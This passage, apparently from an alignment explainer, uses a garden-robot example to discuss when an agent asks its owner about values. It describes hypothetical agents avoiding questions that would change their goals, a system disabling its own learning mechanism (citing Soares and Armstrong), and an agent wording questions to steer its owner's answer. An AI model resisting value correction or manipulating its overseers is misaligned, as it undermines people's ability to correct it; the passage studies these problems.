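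The robot could average over the possible stakes. If −100 and −1 are equally likely, it should go round, and finding out which rule the owner meant is again worth 0.9. The average depends mostly on the larger figure, which is reassuring if the danger is real. But a far-fetched rule can then justify a question if its stakes are enormous, so the robot might ask about the breeze after all.

A system could also treat its current values as certain when deciding whether to ask a question. Suppose the robot cares only about speed but knows that the owner's answer will change its goal. Crossing without asking is worth 1 to it. If it asks, there is a 10% chance that the owner will say "spare the flowers" and it will then go round, so by its current values asking is worth only 0.9. It would avoid asking even if the question took no time or effort. If the robot instead treated both rules as guesses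 about what the owner wants, asking such a question could never make the expected result worse, as long as the answer was reliable.

In Soares's more serious version, a system that values smiling animatronic figures predicts that more training data will lower their rating, so it removes its own learning mechanism. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, likewise argues that an agent's existing values affect how willingly it learns new ones and whether it tries to manipulate the process. He reports a full solution for agents that hold probabilities over utility functions, but says this design may be too restrictive.

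Even an agent that wants an answer can influence what that answer is. Soares notes that designers can't simply forbid a system from affecting its operator, because every question affects the operator in some way. If the garden robot does better when its owner is easy to satisfy, it has a reason to word the question so that the owner says "be quick".
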